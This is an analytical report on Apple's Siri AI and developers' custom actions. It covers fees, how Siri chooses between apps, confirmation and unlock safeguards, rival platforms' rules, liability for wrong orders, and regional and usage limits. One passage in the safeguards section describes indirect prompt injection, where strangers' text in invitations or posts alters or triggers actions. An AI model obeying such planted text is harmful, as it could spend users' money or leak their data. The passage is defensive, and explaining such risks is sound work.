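### Will Apple charge for Siri AI itself?

Apple plans to sell additional requests to heavy users, but it has neither announced nor ruled out charging developers for Siri AI referrals or actions.

The best reason to expect a charge is Apple's own argument for commissions. In the August filing, quoted in *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026), Apple said that its $99 annual developer fee exists to prevent fraud and does not pay for its technology, and that it relies on percentage commissions to "recoup and profit from its investments". By that reasoning, a restaurant that takes a hundred orders a week through Siri AI is using expensive technology without paying for it. The case has also reduced what Apple earns from links, which gives the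 company a motive to look for income elsewhere.

Feeley (2026) goes further in *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent*, predicting that Apple will charge AI agents for access to its devices, as it has charged developers since 2008. He mainly discusses other companies' agents, which need that access. With custom actions, Apple also needs the restaurant's app, because Siri AI can't book a table without an app that takes bookings.

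That need is the main argument against a charge. Several of the largest companies were reluctant to support Siri AI in September even though it was free, and a fee would give them another reason to stay out. A 15% fee on a $40 meal would be $6, which is more than many restaurants make in profit on the order.

For years, Apple has also let Uber and Tesco sell through their apps without charging a commission, although both depend on Apple's software. Apple's developer agreement defines App Intents as one of many documented programming interfaces. Developers of free apps can use these interfaces without signing the separate contract for paid apps.

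A charge would also be awkward to collect. Apple doesn't process the restaurant's payments, so it would have to ask the restaurant what each customer spent. It already does this in the EU, where developers who use other payment methods must report their digital sales every month and Apple can audit their records. Few restaurants would welcome such reporting and audits for takeaway orders. A flat fee per action would be simpler, but the restaurant would pay as much for a free booking that the customer later cancelled as for a large order.

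Developers whom Tsai quoted rejected Apple's reasoning. Matt Garber argued that customers already pay for Apple's technology when they buy its devices. Jeff Johnson complained that a minority of apps pay for everyone, while free apps with large advertising businesses pay Apple no share of their revenue. Apple could use Johnson's complaint to argue for a Siri AI charge, since it would apply to some of the companies behind those free apps.

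Apple seems unlikely to add a separate charge this spring. It needs developers to take part, and a new fee would attract attention from a court and a regulator already examining its existing fees. Apple could introduce a charge later, once businesses depend on orders placed through Siri. A restaurant deciding how much to spend on the integration should allow for that possibility.

### Which of two apps gets the request

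Custom actions generally depend on the customer naming the app or already using it, so someone with two pizza apps who says "order me a pizza" from the home screen will probably have to name one.

Two apps can compete for a request when both hold the same item. The Harbour Street branch, for example, may be listed in both the restaurant's own app and a general booking app. If both apps have indexed the branch and offer a booking action, either could match a request for "the Harbour Street place". Apple has not explained how Siri AI would choose between them.

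The customer might not notice the difference, but the restaurant would. If the booking company charged $1 per diner, the restaurant would pay $4 for a table of four booked through one app and nothing through the other.

Siri AI could ask the customer which app to use, which is the fairest method but would soon become tiresome. It could instead favour the app the customer used last time, as it does for actions that follow a schema. Past use is a reasonable guide to what people want, and a competitor can't simply buy it. But this method favours apps that people already use, including Apple's own, which come with the device. A new calendar app that was better than Apple's might still get few requests unless its users remembered to say its name.

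Apple's commission creates a conflict of interest. Suppose two drill libraries fit the coach's request equally well. One sells through In-App Purchase and pays Apple $3 a month, and the other sells on its website and pays nothing. Apple would earn more if Siri AI picked the first. There is no evidence that commissions affect Siri AI's choices, but an outsider would struggle to detect it if they did. A developer can't see which rival apps each customer has installed or how often Siri AI picks them.

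Apple could also charge developers to have Siri AI choose their apps, though it has announced no plan to do so. It already sells advertisements in App Store search results, and Google pays it billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser. A paid result in a list can be labeled, and the customer can scroll past it, but when Siri AI simply books a table, the customer has no list to look through. The rule against advertising during a Siri request applies to developers, and Apple could write different rules for itself.

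Existing regulation covers some of this. In February, Apple agreed to rank apps in the UK in a "fair, objective and transparent way", without discriminating against rivals of its own services, MacRumors (2026) reported. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) took effect on 1 April and cover App Store search results. People use that search to find apps to install, whereas Siri AI would choose between apps already on the phone. The CMA would probably need to impose a new requirement to cover that choice, which it has the power to do.

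The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, and its definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants. The ban would apply to Siri AI only if the European Commission designated it as one of Apple's regulated services. If Apple brings Siri AI to European iPhones, rival app makers will have good reason to ask for that designation.

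### What a business learns from a request

When Siri AI runs the booking action, the restaurant receives the values its developer asked for, but not necessarily the sentence the customer spoke. If the customer has an account, the restaurant can link those values to a name, a phone number and past visits.

Suppose the customer says, "Get us a quiet table for four on Friday, it's Mum's seventieth." The app receives the day and the number of guests, and perhaps "quiet table" in the field for special requests. If the developer hasn't included a field for the occasion, the restaurant may never learn about the birthday.

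The restaurant learns nothing from a request that never reaches its code. Siri AI might have chosen the booking company's app instead, or misunderstood the customer, who then gave up and phoned. The restaurant would most like to study these failures, but Apple has not announced a report that would show them.

Website owners have the same problem. Rijo (2026) found in *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* that Apple doesn't tell them how often their content appears in Siri's answers or which questions led to it. Microsoft reports when its AI answers cite a site. Google provides some figures on AI performance but withholds clicks and queries.

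Marketers will also find it harder to tell what brought a customer in. Someone might see the restaurant's advertisement on Instagram on Tuesday, ignore the link, and ask Siri AI for a table on Wednesday. The restaurant's records show a booking with no source, so the advertisement gets no credit. Apple already has tools that use cryptographic signatures to confirm when an advertising campaign has led to a result. It could build a similar tool for Siri AI that reports totals without identifying anyone.

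Until then, the restaurant can count how often its booking action runs and how many of those bookings customers keep. The action also works in Shortcuts, so the developer needs to separate those bookings from the ones made through Siri AI before crediting Siri AI. Even then, the count wouldn't show how many customers would have booked anyway. To find out, the restaurant would have to compare similar customers with and without access to the action, which is difficult for a small firm.

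### When the customer never opens the app

A restaurant earns its money from the meal, so it can manage with fewer people opening its app. When they don't open it, the restaurant loses the chance to show a photograph of the dessert, invite them to join a loyalty scheme or ask permission to send notifications. It keeps the account and the order history, and can still email a confirmation, so its relationship with the customer is closer than it would be if a booking company owned the account.

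Apps funded by advertising have more to lose. Suppose a free app for walking routes gets 10,000 visits a day, shows two advertisements per visit and earns $5 per thousand shown, or $100 a day. If Siri AI replaced a quarter of those visits by answering from the app's indexed content, the developer would lose $25 a day and might still be paying to keep the routes up to date. Rijo cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to websites, and an assistant that answers from app content could similarly reduce visits to apps.

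The developer can limit the damage by indexing only a route's name and starting point. Siri AI can then find the walk, but the walker has to open the app for the map. This protects the advertising but makes the integration less useful, and walkers may come to prefer a rival that indexes everything.

Siri integration could help or hurt subscription apps. A coach who asks Siri for drills may use the app's library more often and keep paying for it. Or she may forget which company supplies the drills and cancel when she sees an unfamiliar $10 charge on her statement. The developer could reduce that risk by showing its name clearly in the panel where Siri displays the drill.

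Apple could learn which tasks people ask for across many apps, which would be valuable because it also makes its own apps. It says its servers for AI requests do not keep personal data after answering. The UK commitments also restrict its use of other companies' data, but they concern data from running the App Store and from App Review, not requests to Siri AI. A developer with a popular action would want to know from the spring terms whether Apple may use patterns in users' requests to build a competing feature.

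## Safeguards when Siri acts for the user

Apple already lets developers make Siri AI ask the user for confirmation before running an action, and block the action while the phone is locked. Apple applies some of these protections itself if the action follows a schema. Developers of custom actions have to add more of them on their own, and Apple hasn't said which ones it will require when submissions open in spring 2027.

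### What can go wrong

The simplest mistake Siri AI can make is picking the wrong item. If a customer has tables booked for Friday lunch and Saturday dinner and says "cancel my booking", Siri AI could cancel the one she meant to keep. It can also pick the wrong app, because people no longer always have to name one. Someone waiting for both a taxi and a takeaway may have two Live Activities on the screen, and "change the address" could apply to either. According to Gubarenko's notes, Apple's engineers said that limiting custom actions to apps in the current context reduces this ambiguity. In this example, however, both apps are in the current context.

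Consent is more difficult, because a request rarely covers everything that follows from it. A man who says "get dinner for the four of us" hasn't agreed to spend $90 or to accept a substitute for a dish that has sold out. On the day the preview opened, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that John Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple can be sure users understand the risks. A general understanding of the risks wouldn't help this man much, because he needs to hear the price of his order before he pays.

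Siri AI can also make errors when it moves content between apps. Morgan imagined a coach who finds her "press break" plays in Elite Hoops and then tells Siri AI to email the notes to Coach Jones. If she knows two coaches called Jones and one of them is tonight's opponent, Siri AI could send her game plan to the opponent. Apple's data-sharing guideline offers little protection, since the coach herself asked Siri AI to send the notes.

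Siri AI may also read text written by strangers, such as a calendar invitation or a public post. A language model can mistake that text for an instruction, a weakness called indirect prompt injection. *Secure your app*, a June 2026 Apple session for developers, warns that such text could change the details of an action or trigger a different one. It describes the problem as an active area of research and advises developers to reduce the risk to their own apps.

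Apple's engineers borrowed a test from the programmer Simon Willison. By his account, users are in most danger when an assistant can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An email app meets all three conditions. Apple broadened the third condition to cover any action with side effects, so apps that spend money or delete files can also meet it.

### The controls in App Intents

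A developer's first control is to leave an action out of the Siri AI integration. The restaurant could let Siri AI cancel a booking but keep "delete my account" as a button in the app, and few customers would miss being able to delete their account through Siri.

For the actions they do offer, developers can ask the customer a question while the intent is running. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a June thread on Apple's forum, an engineer described two kinds of request, one for a yes or no and one for a choice from a list. The restaurant could use the second to ask which of the two bookings to cancel. In a session for developers, Apple gave the example of a music app that asks for a new timer's name only if another timer is already running. Similarly, the restaurant should ask which booking to cancel only if the customer has more than one.

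Developers can also require the customer to unlock the device. Siri works from the lock screen, which is useful when the customer's hands are full, but anyone who picks up the phone could try to use it.

| Control | Action that follows a schema | Custom action |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Siri AI may ask by itself; the developer can add a request | The developer should add a request |
| Unlocking the device | Apple sets a minimum, which the developer can only tighten | The developer sets the rule |
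| Choice between similar items | Siri AI may ask before the app's code runs | The developer can ask from the app's code |

Siri AI may sometimes ask for confirmation of custom actions on its own. A reply in Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* said that the system triggers confirmation and authentication based on its assessment of risk, and did not limit this to schemas. But the June session explained only how an action gets its risk label from a schema. Apple had not yet opened Siri AI to custom actions, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the system to confirm them.

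With the preview, developers can also write precautions into an app skill. Morgan's draft includes instructions for Siri AI to ask when it isn't clear which item the coach means, and to settle any doubt about the recipient before sharing. These instructions are sensible, but Siri AI may not follow them. The June session advised developers to start with checks that work the same way every time and treat those that depend on a model as an extra. Under that advice, a skill's precautions would supplement fixed checks such as a confirmation in the app's code.

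However, Morgan can't put a fixed check on the email to Coach Jones, because Elite Hoops only supplies the notes and Mail sends the email. He can keep sensitive notes out of the version that other apps accept, but he has to rely on Siri AI and Mail to get the recipient right.

### Deleting a photo and deleting a drill

In the June session, Apple showed how the system handles a deletion, using an invented social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf. The app's intent for deleting photos follows Apple's schema for that action. The schema marks the action as destructive, and the intent inherits that label without any work by the developer.

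When Siri AI chooses the intent, the system uses the label and what is happening on the device to judge the risk. If it judges the risk to be high, it asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the app's code never runs. The same action can therefore need confirmation at some times and not others. Even setting a timer, which is normally harmless, may sometimes need it.

The schema also has a default rule for locked devices, which in Apple's example requires the user to unlock the phone before deleting a photo. A developer who tried to weaken this rule would get a build error giving the lowest setting allowed.

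Suppose the coach asks Siri AI to delete a drill instead. No schema covers drills, so the developer has to require an unlocked phone and write the confirmation. "Delete Zone Press from your library?" is much better than "Are you sure?" because it lets the coach notice that Siri AI has picked the wrong drill.

If three coaches share the library, one coach's mistake affects the others. Apple's *App Intents updates* describes a setting, added in June 2026, that lets an app declare who owns an item, so that the system can ask for confirmation before a destructive action on shared or public content. The same update also lets apps reverse an action. For deletions, an undo is probably more useful than another confirmation prompt, because people get used to saying yes and the coach may not notice the mistake until she looks for the drill at practice.

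### Paying for a $40 order

A payment needs a different design, because the customer has to approve an amount that Siri AI may not know when it picks the action. The restaurant could arrange an order like this:

1. The customer names the app and asks for two pizzas from Harbour Street, delivered to her flat. Siri AI picks the ordering action and fills in the branch, dishes and address.
2. The phone has to be unlocked before the action runs, because the developer has set that rule.
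3. The app's code checks the menu and calculates the total, $40 with delivery.
4. The code asks the customer to confirm the dishes, address, price and card.
5. If she says yes, the app charges the card. If she says no, it stops.
6. The app returns an order number, which Siri AI reports to her.

Siri AI asks for confirmation (step 3) before the app's code runs (step 4), so if the code calculates the price, Siri AI could ask whether to place the order but not whether $40 is acceptable. In Apple's June example of a payment, an order for tea, the engineers had the assistant ask before every order. That was an assistant that a developer builds inside an app, so the example doesn't settle how Siri AI should handle a price calculated after it asks for confirmation.

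A child could speak to Siri on a parent's unlocked phone, so unlocking the phone doesn't prove who is speaking. The restaurant might therefore ask for a fingerprint or face scan for orders above a certain amount, and a bank would surely want one for every transfer.

The restaurant also has to decide when to skip confirmation. Apple lets developers request confirmation only under certain conditions, and a free booking that the customer can cancel hardly needs it. If Siri asks about every action, customers will stop listening to the questions, including the one about money.

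The connection may fail after the app has charged the card but before the customer hears the result. She may then ask again and order the same pizzas twice. According to Apple, an app can now distinguish a deliberate cancellation from a timeout and clean up after either. The restaurant should also give each order a unique number so that its payment system can detect a repeated request and avoid charging her twice.

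In Apple's *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked three questions that matter more now that Siri AI can place orders: how the system handles an action that fails halfway through a longer request, whether an intent can declare its own level of risk, and whether Apple supports a record of what Siri AI has done for the user. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about another framework and suggested the main forums.

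Apple has tried another form of consent in its own Passwords app, which can change a person's passwords on websites. According to 9to5Mac, the app first asks for temporary access to the verification codes in Messages or Mail, for a period that depends on how many passwords it has to change. Giving permission once for a whole task is less tiresome than answering a question at each step. This would suit a coach who wants to update 50 drills, but it wouldn't suit a purchase if the customer hasn't been told the price.

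### How often assistants complete tasks in phone apps

Confirmation matters less if assistants seldom make mistakes. *MobileWorld*, a December 2025 study by Kong and colleagues, measured how often assistants complete tasks on Android phones, using 201 tasks in 20 apps. About 62% of the tasks involved more than one app, and the average task took 27.8 steps. Software checked whether the assistant had achieved the right result, for example by inspecting an app's database, so an assistant couldn't pass just by saying it had finished.

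The best system, which used one component to plan and another to carry out the steps, completed 51.7% of the 201 tasks. The best model working alone completed 20.9%. Models at the time had particular trouble with tasks that left out a necessary detail, which the agent had to get from a simulated user, and with tasks that required calling outside tools as well as operating the screen.

These rates are a poor forecast for Siri AI. The agents mostly worked by looking at the screen and tapping, while Siri AI can book a table with a single call to code in the restaurant's app, so there are fewer steps that can fail. The researchers also chose difficult tasks, and models have improved a great deal in the past year. Siri AI may not have fully benefited from that improvement, since Viticci wrote in September that Apple's models were "vastly behind" the best American ones on benchmarks.

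The study's findings on missing details apply best here. Even with intents, "cancel my booking" could mean either of two bookings, and an assistant that guesses will sometimes cancel the wrong one. Developers can reduce this risk by having the app's code check for a second match instead of relying on Siri AI to notice it. The study gives no error rate that a restaurant could use for its own action, so the restaurant will have to measure one with Apple's evaluation tools.

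### What OpenAI, Google and Amazon require

Other companies have already had to write rules for assistants that act through outside apps. NowSecure's *What AppSec teams need to know about App Intents* (2026) calls this an industry-wide shift and names Android AppFunctions as Google's counterpart to Apple's approach. OpenAI has apps inside ChatGPT, and Amazon has Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant built on language models.

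OpenAI's rules are the closest model for what Apple has to write. The version OpenAI published around when it opened app submissions in December 2025 required developers to label each tool by its effects, including whether it only reads information and whether it can delete something. ChatGPT uses these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. Developers couldn't use descriptions to tell the model to prefer their app over others. Once OpenAI approved an app, it locked the names and descriptions of the app's tools, and developers had to submit any changes for review.

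Android developers use AppFunctions to mark the functions an assistant may use, and the assistant needs a special permission to call them. The app goes through Google Play's ordinary review. Google said in February 2026 that Gemini was designed to alert people before it completed a sensitive task such as a purchase. This makes the assistant responsible for asking the user, which is convenient for developers but gives them less control over the wording.

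Amazon developed its rules for Alexa skills (voice apps made by other companies) years before it launched Alexa+ in 2025, and newer kinds of Alexa+ integration may have different terms. For digital purchases in a skill, Amazon takes over the conversation, states the price, asks the customer to confirm, and then returns control to the skill.

| | OpenAI, apps in ChatGPT (December 2025) | Google, Android app functions | Amazon, Alexa skills |
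|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Of each app, with a working test account | Ordinary Google Play review | Certification before publication |
| Confirmation | Based on the effects the developer declares | Gemini alerts the user before sensitive tasks | Amazon confirms digital purchases |
| Data | Only what the task needs; no card numbers, health records or passwords | Google Play's rules on disclosure and consent | Privacy policy, and the customer's permission for details such as an address |
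| Purchases | Physical goods only, normally paid for on the seller's site | Google's billing for most digital goods, with regional exceptions | Amazon's system for digital goods; Amazon Pay or a linked account for physical ones |

Apple already has several of these requirements. It reviews apps, expects a working test account, requires consent for data sharing and treats digital goods differently from physical ones. It will probably also require confirmation before a purchase, since all three rivals provide for it in some form and Apple's engineers recommend it.

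Requiring developers to declare what a custom action does would be new. Apple doesn't need such a rule for schemas, which it has labelled itself, but it can't know in advance whether a restaurant's "finish up" action sends a bill or closes a page. Apple could easily copy OpenAI's labels, but a developer could mislabel an action, by accident or to avoid an annoying question, so reviewers would still have to compare the label with what the action does.

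Apple should also adopt OpenAI's ban on descriptions that steer the model away from other apps. The App Review Guidelines are unclear on this point, and adding one sentence would settle it. Locking descriptions would make less difference, because Apple already sees each new version of a skill.

Apple is unlikely to copy the limit to physical goods, because it earns commission on digital sales and already has a payment system with its own confirmation step.

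### Who answers for a wrong order

Suppose the customer wanted two pizzas and twelve arrive. If she said "twelve" by mistake and approved the total, she would have a weak case, though many restaurants would still offer her something to keep her as a customer. If the restaurant's software changed two to twelve, the restaurant is clearly at fault. Fault is harder to assign if Siri AI misinterpreted her request and the restaurant's code correctly carried out the wrong instruction.

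In practice she will complain to the restaurant, which has her money and sent the food. Apple can refund a subscription bought through In-App Purchase because it handled the payment, but it did not handle the payment for the pizzas.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which gives the restaurant a good reason to ask customers to confirm orders, whatever Apple decides. The Act lets a person cancel the effect of a mistake made in dealing with a company's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly and can't have benefited from the order, for example by eating the pizzas. The Act covers the individual's own errors, but it is less clear how a court would treat an error by an assistant speaking for her.

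British rules are stricter for sellers. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a business taking an online order must generally get the customer to explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay; otherwise, the customer isn't bound by the order. A London restaurant that charged a saved card based only on the request "get me a pizza" would be taking a risk. Clearly asking the customer to agree to pay the price first would be much safer.

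Under Apple's standard contracts, Apple bears little of the cost of a mistake. Developers are responsible for their apps and agree to cover Apple's losses from certain claims, while the iPhone's software licence disclaims most promises about how well the software works. Consumer law can override such terms, but few people would sue Apple over a loss as small as an unwanted food order. The spring terms will probably keep this arrangement and make the developer responsible for whatever a custom action does once it runs.

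That would be reasonable for faults in the restaurant's code and for instructions in its own skill. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and a restaurant would be in a similar position if its skill told Siri AI to order by the dozen. It would be harsher for mistakes by a model that the restaurant doesn't control and that Apple can change at any time.

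A dispute over what the customer said may also be hard to settle. The restaurant may have received only the number twelve, and Apple's servers are not meant to keep the request, so the best evidence may be whatever remains on the customer's phone. The restaurant should at least record her confirmation, including the time, the items and the total. It has a reasonable defence if Siri AI asked "Twelve pizzas for $210?" and she said yes, but it should expect to pay for the pizzas if she was never asked.

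## Regions, devices, ages and daily limits

Under today's conditions, an iPhone owner could use a restaurant's booking action only if she is at least 13, lives outside the European Union and mainland China, has a fairly recent model set to one of six languages, and has not used up her daily Siri AI allowance.

### Devices, languages and ages

Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence, as MacTrast's *Apple’s New Siri AI is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* explained in June. The oldest supported iPhones are the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, but the standard iPhone 15 can't run it. Most supported iPads and Macs have an M1 chip or later. Apple Intelligence takes up to 8 GB of storage on most supported devices and up to 14 GB on the most powerful ones.

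Supported phones don't all run the same models. After Apple's June presentation, a developer asked in the forum thread *model variants with Siri AI as it relates to App Intents* whether intents would behave differently on the iPhone Air and 17 Pro, which had the best on-device models at the time. An Apple engineer recommended running the automated tests and trying the app with Siri on any supported device, which together "should ensure your app works well". The engineer did not say the results would be identical across devices, so the restaurant should try its action on an iPhone 15 Pro as well as on the newest model.

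The preview covers the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. It doesn't include watchOS or tvOS, although Siri AI also runs on recent Apple Watches paired with a suitable iPhone, and MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported on an Apple TV that supports it.

Siri AI launched in English, and on 26 October Apple added the languages that Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* had listed in September. Apple Intelligence supports sixteen languages, so a phone can have Apple's AI writing tools but not Siri AI. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, a restaurant in Geneva should be able to take bookings through Siri AI from phones set to French, but a restaurant in Zurich won't get them from phones set to German, because those phones don't have Siri AI.

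Apple's age limit applies to accounts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple ships Siri AI to EU Macs but not to EU iPhones* that accounts for children under 13 don't get the assistant. An app for young children would therefore gain little from custom actions unless parents or teachers also use it. A 14-year-old meets Apple's age limit but can't legally buy wine with dinner, so a restaurant still has to check ages itself.

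### Why European Macs have Siri AI and European iPhones don't

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on services that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and customers. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, and Rijo pointed out that Siri AI is unavailable in the EU on the same two systems. People there can use it on a Mac or a Vision Pro set to a supported language, but not on an Apple Watch, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI.

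Apple and the Commission disagree about what Apple's interoperability duty requires. As MacRumors (2026) summarised the Commission's reading, Apple must give rival assistants the same underlying iPhone capabilities as Siri, with appropriate user consent. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) said the demand would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, allowing it to read messages, buy things and act in any app without the user's ongoing control.

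Apple's alternative was the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between rival assistants and the user's data. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce this software gradually over 18 months. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reported that Apple had presented the idea to regulators in November 2025 but had not built the software, and wanted their approval before starting.

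The Commission refused. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said leaving out the EU was Apple's choice alone and that nothing in the DMA stops the company from launching new products there. Regnier said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the request to a driver asking a police officer to be excused from the speed limit. PYMNTS also quoted him as saying Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

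On his blog, Michael Tsai (2026) sided with the Commission on the exemption and called the Trusted System Agent "vaporware". He observed that Apple doesn't approve App Store apps that break its rules on a promise to comply later, or tell developers whether an app would pass if they built it. Developers now building custom actions without having seen Apple's terms are in a similar position to the one Apple complained about.

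Apple's security argument deserves more weight than its timetable. Assistants can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, as Apple's engineers have warned, and the more apps an assistant can control, the more damage this can do. But Siri AI has the same weakness, and Apple was ready to release it, including to Europeans on the Mac, where the DMA doesn't require Apple to share Siri's access with rivals. The Mac release is consistent with the security argument, but it also makes the dispute look as much about rivals as about safety.

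Eighteen months is also a long head start. If the period had begun with the September release, rivals might have waited until March 2028 for full access, and by then many iPhone owners would have become used to Siri AI.

The two sides have since become more polite. According to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*, the Commission said on 1 July that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had held a "constructive exchange" with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that work was continuing. In November Apple said it was still in talks but gave no date. Both sides have reasons to settle. Europe as a whole brings in nearly 27% of Apple's sales, and the Commission presumably doesn't want Europeans to blame it for a missing feature.

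The Commission's reading suggests that if Siri AI can run a restaurant's custom booking action, a rival assistant should be able to run it too. The restaurant might then reach customers who prefer ChatGPT or Gemini without writing a second integration. But it would also have to trust several assistants to interpret requests correctly, and Apple would need to decide which safeguards apply to all of them.

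### EU developers who sell elsewhere

A software firm in Lyon can sell its app in Toronto but can't try Siri AI on an iPhone in its office.

A developer raised this on Apple's forum in August, in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*. They asked for an option such as remote access to devices or a controlled testing mode, and said they did not want to get around the regional restrictions. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the EU, which is for developers who want Apple to open up features of its systems. The appropriate team might pass the question on, but the reply gave the developer no way to test.

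Three months later Apple invited "any developer" to try the preview. Rui Carmo, whose annoyance Tsai quoted, also called the announcement "highly disingenuous". Tsai put quotation marks around "All" in the title of his post. The criticism is fair for iPhone apps, but it appears that any developer can try the preview on the Mac.

Suppose a firm in Lisbon makes a walking app for iPhones and sells most copies in Brazil. It can write the intents and run Apple's automated tests in Lisbon. If it also has a Mac version, it can try real requests in Portuguese on a Mac, which should reveal badly worded descriptions. But it can't test there how the action behaves on a locked phone or during a walk. It needs a colleague in São Paulo to do that, and after every fix it has to send a new build and wait for a report.

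### China

China's internet regulator added Apple's AI service to its list of approved providers in July but gave no launch date, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026). The service will use Alibaba's Qwen model. China is an important market for Apple, whose iPhone shipments there rose 24.4% year on year in the second quarter, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reported.

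It is unclear whether the approval covers Siri AI. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) interpreted it as covering the features Apple first announced in 2024 and found no clear sign that it extended to the new assistant. Apple says that devices in mainland China will begin with "a core set" of features and that the new features must wait while it works through regulatory requirements. Even if Apple Intelligence arrives there with iOS 27.3 this month, as the press expects, a restaurant in Shanghai probably won't get bookings through Siri AI yet.

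The design of the mainland China edition may be a further obstacle, because custom actions currently depend on Apple's servers. TechNode reported that code in a test version of iOS 27 pointed to a mainland edition that handles requests on the device, without sending them to Apple or its local partner. Apple would therefore need another way to run custom actions in China, unless it dropped the on-device approach.

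Apple Intelligence also doesn't currently work on devices bought in mainland China, so a visitor from Shanghai who bought their phone there couldn't use the booking action in Toronto. On a phone bought elsewhere, Apple turns the features off only if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there. Siri AI doesn't yet support Chinese, which also limits the audience in Taiwan and Singapore.

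### The daily limits

Apple limits the use of Siri AI because it relies on powerful server models. The limit can vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on Apple's systems. Users who reach the limit must wait for what Apple calls a "time out period". Apple has not published how many requests it allows or how long the wait lasts.

Apple described daily limits as already in force on one support page, but said on another that it would introduce them "in the future". Developers should assume that some limit will apply by the time customers get custom actions.

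Apple plans to charge for increased access. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) quoted a June statement in which Apple had already tied more generous limits to most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service. The paid access may therefore come with a storage plan that many people already have, although the word "most" suggested that the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify.

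Apple hasn't said whether a request that runs another company's action counts towards the limit, but it almost certainly does. Apple lists Siri AI among the features with limits and doesn't exempt other companies' apps, and its servers have to interpret the request before the other company's code can run. That code runs on the phone and the other company's servers, so Apple has little reason to count that part.

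A complicated request will probably use more of the allowance than a simple one. "Book a table for four on Friday" may need a single tool call, while planning a birthday dinner with a skill could need a dozen. This gives developers another reason to combine steps that always go together.

Some orders could be subject to two limits, because Apple lists the use of its cloud models by other companies' apps as a separate limited feature. If the restaurant's app uses one of those models to turn an allergy note into kitchen instructions, that request could hit the limit and fail even though Siri AI understood the order. The app should then send the kitchen the customer's original words.

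The effect on an order would depend on when the customer reached the limit:

- Before Siri AI chooses an action, nothing happens to the order. The customer can open the app and place it there.
- Between two actions, she may have pizzas in her basket that nobody has told the kitchen about.
- After the payment code has started, the limit shouldn't stop it, but Siri AI might not be able to tell her that the order went through.

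These are inferences from the design. Apple could remove most of the risk by refusing only new requests and letting those already begun finish, but it hasn't promised to. The restaurant should send its own notification for every order, so that a customer who hears nothing from Siri doesn't assume the order failed.

Apps should also always let people change or cancel bookings and orders without Siri AI. Suppose a hotel allows free cancellation until 6 p.m. and a guest reaches her daily Siri AI limit at 5:50. If she can cancel only through Siri AI, she may lose her deposit. This could happen more often at busy times, such as dinner, when many people order at once, because Apple may tighten limits when demand is high.

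### What could change by spring

Apple controls some of these limits and could, for example, add the Apple Watch or more languages in an ordinary software update. The other limits depend on regulators, the law or the customer's device. The last column below is a judgement, since Apple has given no dates for these changes.

| Limit | What a change depends on | Chance by spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
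| Six languages | Apple | Good; it added five within six weeks of launch |
| No custom actions on Apple Watch or Apple TV | Apple | Possible |
| Size of the daily limits | Apple and its server capacity | Possible in either direction |
| No iPhone testing for EU developers | Mainly Apple, which could offer remote devices | Possible, but it has shown no sign of it |
| Minimum age of 13 | Apple and children's privacy laws | Low |
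| No Siri AI on EU iPhones | Apple and the European Commission | Low |
| No Siri AI in mainland China | Apple and Chinese regulators | Low |
| No support on older iPhones | The customer buying a newer one | None for the phones themselves |

Even if Apple and the Commission reach an agreement, Siri AI might not come to European iPhones immediately, because the agreement could require Apple to build the Trusted System Agent first. A quick launch would probably require the Commission to accept some form of the gradual introduction it rejected in June.

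A business can estimate its audience from records it may already have. Suppose a restaurant's app has 10,000 users in Canada, 6,000 of them have a supported iPhone, and 5,400 of those have it set to English or French. The booking action could reach at most 5,400 people, minus those who are under 13 or never use Siri. A chain with most of its branches in Germany could make the same estimate and reasonably decide to wait.
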